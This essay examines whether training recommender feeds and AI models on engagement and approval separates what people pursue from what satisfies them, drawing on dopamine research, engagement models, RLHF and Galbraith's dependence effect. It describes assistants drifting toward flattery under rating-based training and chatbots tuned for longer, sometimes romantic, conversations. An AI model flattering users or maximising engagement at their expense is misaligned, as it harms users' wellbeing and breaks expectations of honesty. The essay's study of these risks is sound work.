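# Does training AI on user approval and engagement separate what people pursue from what satisfies them?

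## What it means for pursuit to part from satisfaction

Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees on services such as YouTube, Instagram and X. They learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour like clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from approval, meaning explicit favourable judgements like a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Critics of advertising accused firms of teaching people to want things that did them little good. A similar worry about these systems is that training on engagement and approval leads people to seek things that satisfy them less.

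One participant in *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had passed. She kept choosing to continue, and a log of her viewing time would look the same as that of someone who had spent two happy hours. The study followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week. They rated 1,445 social media sessions for regret, usually soon after closing the app. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, so her evening was extreme. Regret was much more strongly associated with overrunning an intended stopping point than with session length. In a statistical model containing both, the coefficient was 0.72 for overrun and 0.18 for duration. However, participants reported the overrun and the regret in the same short survey, and people who are cross with themselves may well remember having meant to stop sooner.

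Pursuit here means whatever a person seeks out, chooses or returns to, and satisfaction means how good that thing is for them by their own standards. The gap is a difference between the two that recurs and tends to run in one direction. One wasted evening does not count, since everybody misjudges an evening now and then.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. The two hours reveal a preference for scrolling, but another participant in the same study stated a different preference, wishing it were possible to tell an app to show only friends' updates. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the same mismatch in 17 people whose phones captured the screen every five seconds for a week. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone,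 they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. Getting sidetracked added only slightly to their regret, though, which is a reason not to treat stated preferences as the truth about satisfaction, because people can sincerely ask for documentaries and then find them dull.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists' account of how people can pursue something without enjoying it much began with experiments on rats. In the 1980s most neuroscientists took dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to be the source of pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) report that when experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts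 of rats' brains, the animals no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Yet when an experimenter put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more pleasure in it.

Berridge called the pleasure "liking" and the drive "wanting", or, more technically, incentive salience. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes incentive salience as the pull that a cue acquires when the brain associates it with a reward. The cue attracts the animal's attention and draws the animal toward it, typically in a short burst of desire. Deliberate desire, which relies on memory and a prediction of what an action will bring, is a separate process, though the two usually occur together.

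One experiment shows how far pursuit and satisfaction can separate. Rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a mouthful of water three times as salty as the ocean, and they shrank from it. Experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. They had only disgusting memories of the lever, and what drew them to it was the cue combined with the state of their bodies.

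In addiction, the split between wanting and liking lasts. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people over-reactive to drug cues, so that wanting grows while liking stays level or falls. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients may experience strong new urges, which in some cases turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. In the most extreme demonstration, experimenters stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats met an electrified rod. The rats then climbed over a barrier to touch the rod again and again, although the shocks stayed unpleasant.

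These results don't apply directly to everyday phone use. In *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) write that wanting and liking work "in sync under normal circumstances". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the brain systems involved, adds that the known exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, or conditions such as addiction. Social media use seems to fall between normal circumstances and these exceptions. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) asked 411 young adults how much they enjoyed social media and how strong their urges to use it were. The two scores correlated moderately, at 0.38, which leaves room for many people to feel strong urges towards something they only mildly enjoy. A month-long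 trial has since measured wanting and liking separately in people using conversational AI.

Pursuit and satisfaction can separate even when wanting and liking match. Someone who loses track of time watching videos may want each one as much as they like it, and still wish the next morning that they had gone to bed. Habit, poor forecasting or the lack of a natural stopping point could each cause this without any unusual change in dopamine. Showing that most users are not addicted would therefore not settle whether what they pursue satisfies them.

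### Three measures of satisfaction

Satisfaction can mean more than liking, which is pleasure in the moment. Researchers measure at least three kinds of satisfaction: enjoyment at the time, later endorsement (whether the person is glad of it in retrospect), and wellbeing (how their life is going overall). The same experience can rate well on one and badly on another. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her business plan and enjoys the praise it gives her. Three months later, when the bank has turned the plan down, she wishes the assistant had found the gap in the budget, though her life as a whole may be no worse. Or suppose a man stays up every night messaging an old friend. He enjoys it and would defend it to anyone, but he is sleeping five hours a night.

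The survey by File and colleagues shows why measuring only one of wanting, liking and wellbeing cannot settle the other two. They asked 749 people about substances and habits, including social media, and followed up on those that each person admitted to overdoing. Wanting, measured by how much willpower people imagined needing to resist, rose with heavier and more severe use, while liking did not change. People with more problem use also reported lower wellbeing on a separate scale. A researcher who asked only about enjoyment would have missed both patterns. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the habits lowered wellbeing or unhappy people took them up.

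Even two retrospective judgements of the same few minutes may be only weakly related. Ahmed and colleagues asked about regret and meaningfulness in the same survey, and the correlation was only −0.18. A session can evidently be meaningless without being regretted. Some of their interviewees also said that when they scrolled to avoid a task, they felt regret from the start, so regret does not always come afterwards.

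Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that liking is the brain's immediate estimate of a thing's long-run worth, which later experience can cancel. If this is right, enjoyment is generally decent evidence of long-run worth, but it is weakest when the downsides appear late.

### How feeds and assistants learn from people

X is the easiest feed to describe, because its engineers published the code in January 2026, as PPC Land, a trade publication, reported. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then predicts, for each post, the probability that this user will engage with it in various ways. According to X, the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026) lists likes, replies, reposts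 and video watch time among the actions that raise a score, and blocks, mutes, reports and taps on "not interested" among those that lower it:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photograph has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An insulting political post has a 2% chance of each, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. The insulting post ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to "like" it, because someone decided to weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like. The model's predictions of this user's behaviour may be perfect. The user's reactions can then serve as training data for the next version.

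Assistants take a longer route. A company starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and has it write two or more answers to the same request. A person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the company trains a second model, the preference model, to give every answer a score r, such that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

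If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time, and if A leads by 2 points, it should win about 88% of the time. The company then adjusts the assistant by trial and error so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The person making the choices isn't involved in that last stage, so the assistant trains against a reward model that stands in for them. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this model reduces complex preferences to a single number, and that people's preferences can shift even while they work through a batch of examples. Whatever wins comparisons raises the score, but the score doesn't show whether an answer won because it was correct or because it sounded confident.

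Who supplies the signal matters a good deal. Paid raters compare answers to requests that are usually not their own, often under written guidelines, and they never live with the consequences. A thumbs rating comes from the actual user, who knows what they needed, but typically at the moment of reading and only from those who bother to click. Both of these measure approval, while session length measures engagement. Session length covers every user but involves no judgement, so a long session could mean a fascinating conversation or an assistant that needed six attempts to answer a question.

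Session length and similar measures can shape a chatbot even when no training step uses them as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes testing every model update on live users, with one group getting the new version and another the old. The developers judged success mainly by percentage gains in breadth of engagement, averaged over all users in the group, and in depth, averaged over only those who engaged. They also tracked other measures, such as how often the chatbot wrongly refused a request. If developers keep updates because they raise engagement, the product will come to contain whatever raises it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that this could include romantic messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. These logs came from people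 with unusually heavy use, some with tens of thousands of messages, and people may turn romantic when they are already settling in for a long talk.

Some measures of engagement may reflect wanting more than others do. In Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, hours spent on social media were about equally associated with liking and wanting (coefficients of 0.17 and 0.16), while how often people checked was associated mainly with wanting (0.39, against 0.10 for liking). These are self-reports from a single point in time, but they suggest that a system rewarded for return visits would track urges more closely than one rewarded for time spent.

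### Four links, and two kinds of harm

The claim that such training leads people towards things that satisfy them less is really a chain of claims:

1. The signal departs from satisfaction. People click on or approve of some things that do less for them than the alternatives would, and they do so in a consistent direction.
2. Training follows the signal. The system comes to supply more of those things than it otherwise would.
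3. Use changes wants. After time with the system, people seek those things more than they would have without it.
4. Nothing corrects the result. Users do not leave or adjust their habits, and the company does not notice and retrain.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If clicks were merely noisy, errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel, and a large enough dataset would still roughly show what people value. Training might also follow a bad signal only partway, because other data or the penalty in RLHF limits it. The negative weights on blocks and reports in X's feed are one attempt at correction, and screen-time limits are another. Ahmed and colleagues' interviewees had tried such limits and described dismissing or ignoring them, and one described scrolling further out of defiance.

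The third link separates two easily confused kinds of harm. A system can exploit a gap that users already have between what they pursue and what satisfies them. The woman with the phone may always have been prone to lose an evening to whatever was nearest, and an efficient feed keeps something near. She scrolls more, but she wants the same things as before. A system can also create or widen a gap by changing what users want, so that after a year she reaches for the phone at moments when she once wouldn't have felt drawn to it. This second harm is a preference shift, and it requires the third link, while exploitation needs only the other three.

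Use would rise whether a feed was exploiting an existing weakness or changing what people want, so rising use can't show which is happening. The surveys of regret and wanting above can't either, because they compare sessions or people and don't follow the same person's wants from before they used the system to after. An experiment could help if it assigned people to a system at random, measured wanting and satisfaction along the way, and then took the system away. If the feed was only exploiting a weakness, the gap between wanting and satisfaction should largely close when the feed changes. If the feed had changed what people want, the wanting should persist, much as sensitisation to drugs persists for months or years after the last dose, according to Robinson and Berridge.

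## The view that optimising for behaviour is enough to open a gap

On this view, a company can open a gap between what people pursue and what satisfies them just by inferring what they want from what they do, even if it neither wants the gap nor gains from it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an imaginary smart pantry that learns what a household eats and keeps it in stock. The maker sells the pantry like any other appliance and wants the owner to enjoy it for years and recommend it to friends. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has controlled it by buying only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large ones. Its forecasts of what the owner will eat may be excellent, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to, and the maker gains nothing.

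Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that real algorithms go wrong in this way, and note that algorithms built by governments and non-profit organisations also fall short. But algorithms can fall short for many reasons, so this shows only that removing the profit motive doesn't guarantee a good algorithm. The best support for the claim that learning from behaviour would be enough by itself to open a gap comes from a mathematical model.

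### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user going through a feed one item at a time. They divide the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. The platform in their model aims to satisfy the deliberate self as fully as it can, but it can observe only how long people stay.

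The impulsive self reacts first to each item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to stay, taking into account that it may then lose control again for several items. It uses the same kind of forecast to decide whether to open the app in the first place.

Four quantities describe the situation:

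- p, the moreishness of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so carries the user on automatically.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still has an appetite for more. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from any later item.
- v̄, the value, is what an average item is worth to the deliberate self while the appetite lasts.
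- W, the outside option, is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the deliberate self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those items brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second phase the user would like to leave but keeps going until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each one costs the user W, because the time is gone and the item was worth nothing. If T is the length of the session and S is the deliberate self's satisfaction, net of what the time was worth elsewhere, then:

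expected T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness and span both lengthen the session (T), but moreishness lowers satisfaction (S), while span raises it as long as the items are worth more than the alternative. A platform that measures only T therefore can't tell which of the two it has increased. Of the usual measures of satisfaction, S is the closest to later endorsement because it excludes the impulsive self's enjoyment.

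### Gossip against woodworking

Suppose a platform can show a user either celebrity gossip or woodworking videos. Let W be 1, so that satisfaction is measured in units of what the user would get from spending one item's worth of time elsewhere. The user's span is 0.8 for both, so they want five items on average. The gossip is hard to stop watching and not worth much, while the woodworking videos are easy to stop watching and worth more.

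| | Gossip | Woodworking |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an item (v̄) | 2 | 3 |
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Items the user wanted | 5 | 5 |
| Items after the user had had enough | 4 | 0.25 |
| Expected session length (T) | 9 | 5.25 |
| Expected satisfaction (S) | 1 | 9.75 |

For the gossip, satisfaction is (2 − 1)/0.2 − 0.8/0.2 = 1. For the woodworking, it is (3 − 1)/0.2 − 0.2/0.8 = 9.75. A platform that maximises session length picks the gossip, so the user gets about a tenth of the satisfaction the woodworking would have given.

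The platform might then look for still more moreish gossip. Each item the user watches after having had enough lowers their satisfaction by one unit, so at a moreishness of 5/6 the session reaches ten items and satisfaction falls to zero. If moreishness rises any further, the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net satisfaction. The platform sees engagement climb steadily until the user abruptly quits, much as heavy users sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

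### When engagement misleads and when it doesn't

Two theorems describe the limits of this effect. The first applies when the content that maximises session length differs from the content that maximises satisfaction, with each strictly worse on the other's measure. The engagement-maximising content must then be more moreish, or have both a longer span and a lower value per item.

The combination of long span and low value is easy to overlook because it involves no lapse of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short, simple one would have done. Suppose nothing is moreish (p = 0), and the user's time is worth 1 per item elsewhere. If the series has a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.2 per item, the user watches ten items and gains 2. If a short guide has a span of 0.5 and a value of 4 per item, the user watches two items and gains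 6. The user never stays with the series longer than they want to, and its items are worth slightly more on average than what they would otherwise do, but they gain only a third as much as they would from the guide.

The theorem lists the ways engagement can mislead, but it doesn't imply that moreish content is always worse. A funny lecturer may be both harder to stop watching and better to learn from. Suppose that content with no moreishness has a value of 2, and that every 0.1 of added moreishness adds 0.08 to the value, with the span still at 0.8. Satisfaction then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at a moreishness of 0.5, where sessions last six items. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to satisfaction. But a platform that optimised only for session length would keep raising moreishness to almost 0.9, where sessions last more than 13 items and satisfaction has fallen to zero.

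The other theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a good guide throughout. Suppose that no content on offer has a moreishness above some limit α, and that the value of all of it lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then the satisfaction that an engagement-maximising platform delivers falls short of the best possible by no more than

2β × (session length at the best possible) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

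If α and β are both 0.1, the typical value is 3 and the most satisfying session lasts five items, then the shortfall is at most about 1.3, compared with a best possible satisfaction of around 10. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a party host can safely keep refilling, and contrast it with potato chips. Their conference poster gives the example of calculus tutorials, where the most-viewed one might simply be the best. A library of lectures of similar quality would probably meet both conditions. A general feed of friends' news, outrage, gossip and tutorials probably wouldn't, because its items differ widely in both moreishness and value.

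Mixing sources doesn't help much. When a platform draws items at random from several sources, the mixture's parameters are weighted averages of the sources' parameters. An even mixture of the gossip and the woodworking gives sessions of six items and a satisfaction of 6.5. Every increase in the share of gossip lengthens the session, so a platform that adjusted the mixture to lengthen sessions would end up showing only gossip.

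Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a well-meaning platform could try to find out which kind of content it has. One is to survey people after their sessions and check whether long sessions satisfied them more than short ones. When p is greater than q, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer, since a very long session probably means the user couldn't stop. But this test can miss the problem. In the gossip example, p and q are equal and v̄ is exactly twice W, so the formulas give an average satisfaction of 1 for sessions of every length. A survey of gossip viewers would find no link between length and satisfaction, even though the woodworking would have served them nearly ten times as well.

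Asking people how much of the session they wanted would be more revealing, because in the model all the harm from moreishness comes from items watched after the user has had enough. This fits the link Ahmed and colleagues found between regret and overrunning. A platform could also count how many people open the app at all, or add reminders to take a break and see how many users leave when reminded. So in this model, learning from behaviour is enough to cause harm only if the platform relies on session length without checking it against anything else. Whether a platform checks and acts on what it finds could well depend on its motives.

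### Losing satisfaction without losing self-control

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a user who has no impulsive self. The user visits a platform repeatedly and each time chooses between two items that the platform recommends and an outside option, such as doing something else. An item's value to the user varies randomly around a base value from visit to visit, but the user always knows which option is best and takes it.

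Items are either popular or niche. Popular items have the same modest base value for everyone. Niche items disappoint most people and delight a few. If a fraction f of users are enthusiasts, a niche item has a base value of (1 − f)/f for them and −1 for everybody else, so its average base value is zero. With f at 1%, enthusiasts value niche items at 99, compared with, say, 1 for a popular item. The platform can identify the enthusiasts only by showing people niche items that most of them won't choose.

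Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show anyone a niche item. They compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one item of each type, and stops showing niche items if the estimated chance that the user is an enthusiast falls below its starting value. When popular items have a value of 1 and the platform gives heavy weight to future visits (a discount factor of 0.99), this exploring policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average satisfaction by 53.4%.

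The two figures differ so much because engagement measures whether a user chose something, not how much it was worth to them. When only popular items are on offer, users choose one on about 84% of visits. Finding an enthusiast's niche can raise that to at most 100%, but it raises their satisfaction per visit from about 2 to about 99.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the values Besbes and colleagues assumed. As enthusiasts become rarer, the value they place on niche items grows in proportion, so the average gain hardly shrinks however few of them there are. Almost everyone else gains nothing from the exploration. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of values and a platform that knew nothing in advance, and found large losses of satisfaction in some versions but not in all. Whether this amounts to a gap between pursuit and satisfaction is debatable, since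 users always pursue the best thing they can see. The enthusiasts miss out because the platform never shows them what they would have liked most.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) makes a more general argument about goals that the designer leaves out of the measure. In its example, the designer of a feed cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The user's attention is limited, so more of one means less of another. Specifically, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, because they are easier to measure, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. Total utility rises at first and then falls, so a designer who checked the results early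 would have seen an improvement.

### Recovering satisfaction from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using return visits to separate impulse from satisfaction, which session length may mix up. The reasoning is that a session that was merely hard to stop may bring a person back soon afterwards, but this effect wears off, whereas a session that was worth the time keeps bringing them back. The researchers were all working at Meta, so at least some people at a company that runs large feeds were looking for alternatives to engagement.

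They describe the rate at which a user opens the app as

rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the user's baseline rate of visits and s is the time since the past session. The session has impulsive appeal a₁ and is worth a₂ to the deliberate self. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so the impulsive effect halves in a quarter of the time the other takes.

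Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a platform could recover both of the user's tastes from the timing of visits alone. The proof assumes that the impulsive effect fades at a different speed from the effect of utility, and the platform can tell which is which only if the impulsive effect fades faster. It also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, and that the platform already knows the features of each item. The content must vary enough to reveal every dimension of the user's taste, but stay the same over at least one short interval.

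They tested the method on simulated users who behaved exactly as the equation describes. Ranking items by the recovered utility gave these users the highest satisfaction possible in that set-up. Ranking by a blend of utility and impulsive appeal, which stood in for engagement, gave them almost half as much satisfaction once the two tastes were even slightly opposed. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate the tastes.

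Some of these assumptions look doubtful for real feeds. Most recommender systems adapt what they show to what the user did on earlier visits. A more serious problem is that urges can last, as sensitisation to drug cues does, and in Wadsley and Ihssen's survey frequent checking was associated mainly with wanting. If a feed built up a lasting habit, the method would count the habit as utility, because the equation identifies utility only by its slowly fading effect. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use. They cite studies in which satisfaction and long-term retention were associated, and they expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on the whole, even where the model is only roughly right. But return visits could easily be a worse guide than engagement for someone who checks an app dozens of times a day and gets little from it.

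### What the models hold fixed

In all of these models, people want the same things at the end as at the start. The gossip viewer's impulsive self is no stronger after a year of gossip than on the first day. If the platform switched to woodworking, the next session would last about five items and satisfaction would recover at once. The models therefore show exploitation rather than a preference shift. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person gets from future consumption, and they leave habit formation to later work.

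The model may also understate the harm. In it, the deliberate self forecasts each visit correctly on average and stays away when the forecast is bad, so a platform can lose its benefit to the user but can't leave the user worse off than if it didn't exist. Real people may forecast badly. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks reported higher wellbeing, which is hard to explain if they had correctly judged that Facebook was worth their time.

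It may also overstate the harm, because it gives the impulsive self's pleasure no weight. Somebody who stays for four more items of gossip may enjoy them, and might object to a theorist dismissing that enjoyment. Counting it doesn't always change the result. If those extra items were exactly as good as the outside option, the gossip would score 5 and the woodworking 10, so the platform would still have picked the less satisfying feed. But if the gossip had the same value per item as the woodworking, the two would tie, and the longer sessions would have done no harm. The harm therefore depends largely on whether moreish content also tends to be less valuable, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p, q or v̄ for any real platform. They show that good intentions and accurate predictions aren't sufficient protection, but field evidence is needed to establish how often actual feeds resemble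 the gossip.

### From session length to thumbs ratings

The model is about continuing, and a thumbs-up on an assistant's answer is a judgement that somebody stops to make. No impulse has to carry the person on to another item. That ought to make ratings a better signal, and Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build this into a model of their own. Each item has an enrichment u, which is its real worth to the user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate pull. Both choices and ratings depend on a blend of the two:

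score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight on enrichment, λ, is higher for ratings than for choices, since people tend to reflect more when they rate. In the simulations it is typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. Suppose an assistant can give a frank answer with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, or flattery with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9. With the choice weights, flattery scores 7.5 and the frank answer 3.5. With the rating weights, the frank answer scores 6.5 and flattery 4.5, so a system that learned from ratings would correctly choose the frank answer.

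Suppose a third answer contains most of the frank one's substance and a good deal of praise, with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 9. Its rating score is 6.75, narrowly higher than the frank answer's. At these weights, ratings favour the wrong answer whenever its advantage in temptation is more than three times its shortfall in enrichment. Training on ratings would therefore tend to remove crude flattery but leave flattery that reduces enrichment only slightly, though an optimiser that searches through enough answers may find many of that kind. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment has a higher weight in ratings because rating is more deliberate, but they don't measure that weight.

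*The Inversion Problem* offers some indirect support for this view. An audit of Facebook found that the Feed, which learns from quick reactions, gave a lower rank to posts by friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those posts equally. The system that suggests new friends, which learns from more considered choices, didn't show the same pattern. This finding concerns bias, not satisfaction, but it suggests that people's more deliberate choices reflect less of what they would disown. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues add that a less biased system can still be biased.

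A better signal doesn't always lead to a better outcome, either. In one of Anwar and colleagues' simulations, the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than what users could do elsewhere. Recommending by clicks then enriched users more than recommending by ratings, because the highly rated items didn't keep people from leaving for something worse. An assistant that gives excellent advice in an unpleasant tone may also lose users to something worse.

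A person who rates an assistant's answer on the spot can think carefully and still not know whether it is any good, a weakness that none of these models captures. The woman with the business plan could have thought hard before clicking thumbs-up and still missed the hole in her budget. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) attributes the problem to timing, because people give feedback before anyone has acted on the answer. The two-selves model doesn't support this worry, because it assumes that the deliberate self always knows what an item was worth. The case against thumbs ratings therefore needs separate evidence, such as comparisons between what people approve of at first and what they endorse later.

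The model applies more directly to chatbots that companies tune for engagement, like the one in *CharacterFlywheel*. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) is mainly about users who try to steer an algorithm by engaging less, but it also describes a person in weeks of therapy with a psychologist chatbot. The person's deliberate self decides to begin each conversation and chooses its mode, and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. If the company keeps whichever mode produces the longest conversations, it is in the same position as the platform choosing between gossip and woodworking.

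## The view that the gap comes from sellers who profit by it

The maker of the imaginary smart pantry gained nothing when its owner ate more Doritos, but an older explanation of the gap starts with sellers who profit from it. In *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) asked why rich countries still treated producing ever more goods as urgent when most of their people had enough to eat. The standard answer was that people wanted the goods, but Galbraith thought this failed if producers had created those wants.

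### The dependence effect

Economists already accepted that the more bread a person has, the less another loaf is worth. If people buy the most important things first, then what they add as they get richer ought to matter less and less. Economists avoided this conclusion by declining to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. Who could prove that hunger had once hurt a man more than envy of his neighbour's car hurts him now? Galbraith admitted that he couldn't refute this, so he attacked a different assumption, that wants originate with the consumer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

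1. The usual case for producing more is that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. A want supports that case only if it would exist without the production that satisfies it.
3. In an affluent society, production increasingly creates the wants that it satisfies.
4. So the fact that production satisfies people's wants doesn't show that more production leaves them better off.

Galbraith called this the dependence effect. It works actively through advertising and passively through emulation, when people want what their neighbours have bought. Emulation can happen without any sales effort, so even in his account the profit motive isn't the only source of new wants.

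To defend the second premise, Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, finding him the shirts would help him. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons.

Galbraith's conclusion, that welfare at a higher level of production "may be the same" as at a lower one, is more modest than its reputation. Suppose a household has ten wants and can afford to satisfy eight. Production grows until the household can afford thirteen, but by then advertisements and neighbours have raised its wants to fifteen. Two wants go unmet before and after. If satisfaction depends on how many wants go unmet, the household has gained nothing, but if each satisfied want adds something to life, it has gained from five more satisfied wants.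 Galbraith's argument relies on the first way of counting, which he didn't show to be right.

The dependence effect is a claim about how preferences change. The man whose demons make him want shirts may still love the shirts. There is a gap between pursuit and satisfaction only if people also get less from the things they newly want than their pursuit of them would suggest.

Galbraith's main evidence that advertisers create wants was how much they spent. He reported that they spent about ten billion dollars in 1956, and that the total had been rising by more than a billion a year. But two detergent makers can spend heavily to take each other's customers without making anybody want cleaner clothes. Galbraith also argued that nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food. That is true, but an advertisement can still help him by telling him where to buy food cheaply.

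### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would want few of the goods of civilised life if nobody produced them. He thought the innate wants were probably only food, shelter and sex. But he objected that nothing follows from this about how much the other wants matter. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and schools work hard to give children a taste for literature. If a want mattered little because its object had created it, literature and every other art would be worth little.

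This is a good objection to the premise that a want counts only if it arises independently. It also supports the second way of counting in the household example. Someone who has learned to love Jane Austen and owns her novels seems to have gained something, even if they now want more books than they can afford.

Third Bit's *Manufacturing Preferences*, a blog post that restates Galbraith's argument, gives a less attractive example of a learned taste. In 1929 Edward Bernays, a publicist working for the American Tobacco Company, hired women to smoke on Fifth Avenue in New York and called their cigarettes "torches of freedom". Women learned to want cigarettes much as schoolchildren learn to want novels, but many of the women later died of cancer. A taste should be judged by whether satisfying it disappoints or harms people by their own standards, not by where it came from. By the same test,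 novels are worth having because readers are glad to have read them, which sales figures alone can't establish.

Hayek also objected that no producer can determine what a particular person wants. Producers all try to influence consumers, but each competes with the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". A cereal company in 1961 broadcast the same advertisement to millions of people, whereas a feed selects each item for one person and records the reaction. This brings a seller closer to the power Hayek doubted, though choosing what somebody sees is still far from determining what they want.

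Competition may also protect people less well than Hayek supposed. *Addictive Platforms* (2022) models services that can sacrifice quality to hold attention. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but it gives people who have joined more reason to spend each extra minute there. When attention is scarce, adding competitors can make the services worse, because each tries to take time from the others.

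### How a cheap substitute displaces what people want

In a newer account from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a group that works on redesigning markets, sellers don't need to create wants. People already want companionship, love or a good therapist, and sellers supply a less satisfying substitute. The institute's essay *Coasean Compression* attributes this to the limits of contracts. A laptop buyer can specify the memory and battery life and return the machine if it falls short. Someone looking for a partner can't write a contract for "genuine connection", and no dating app could safely promise it, so the app sells swipes. The app then has a reason not to help customers find a partner, because those who find one leave.

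The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Baumol's Sawdust* (2026) gives three reasons why competitors may not sell what would satisfy people, even though there is unmet demand for it. The title refers to the sawdust that nineteenth-century merchants mixed into coffee and to the economist William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as it did a century ago. As other industries become more productive and wages rise, the quartet becomes relatively expensive.

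The essay's main example is a therapist who charges $200 a session and competes with a new app that costs $10 a month. Suppose a client sees her four times a month and values the sessions at $1,000 a month and the app at $50. Therapy leaves him $200 better off and the app $40, so he stays with the therapist. When her fee rises to $300, therapy costs him $1,200 a month and he switches to the app. He is now $160 a month worse off, although he chose the better option both times. A change in relative prices alone can therefore reduce satisfaction without opening a gap between what people pursue and what satisfies them.

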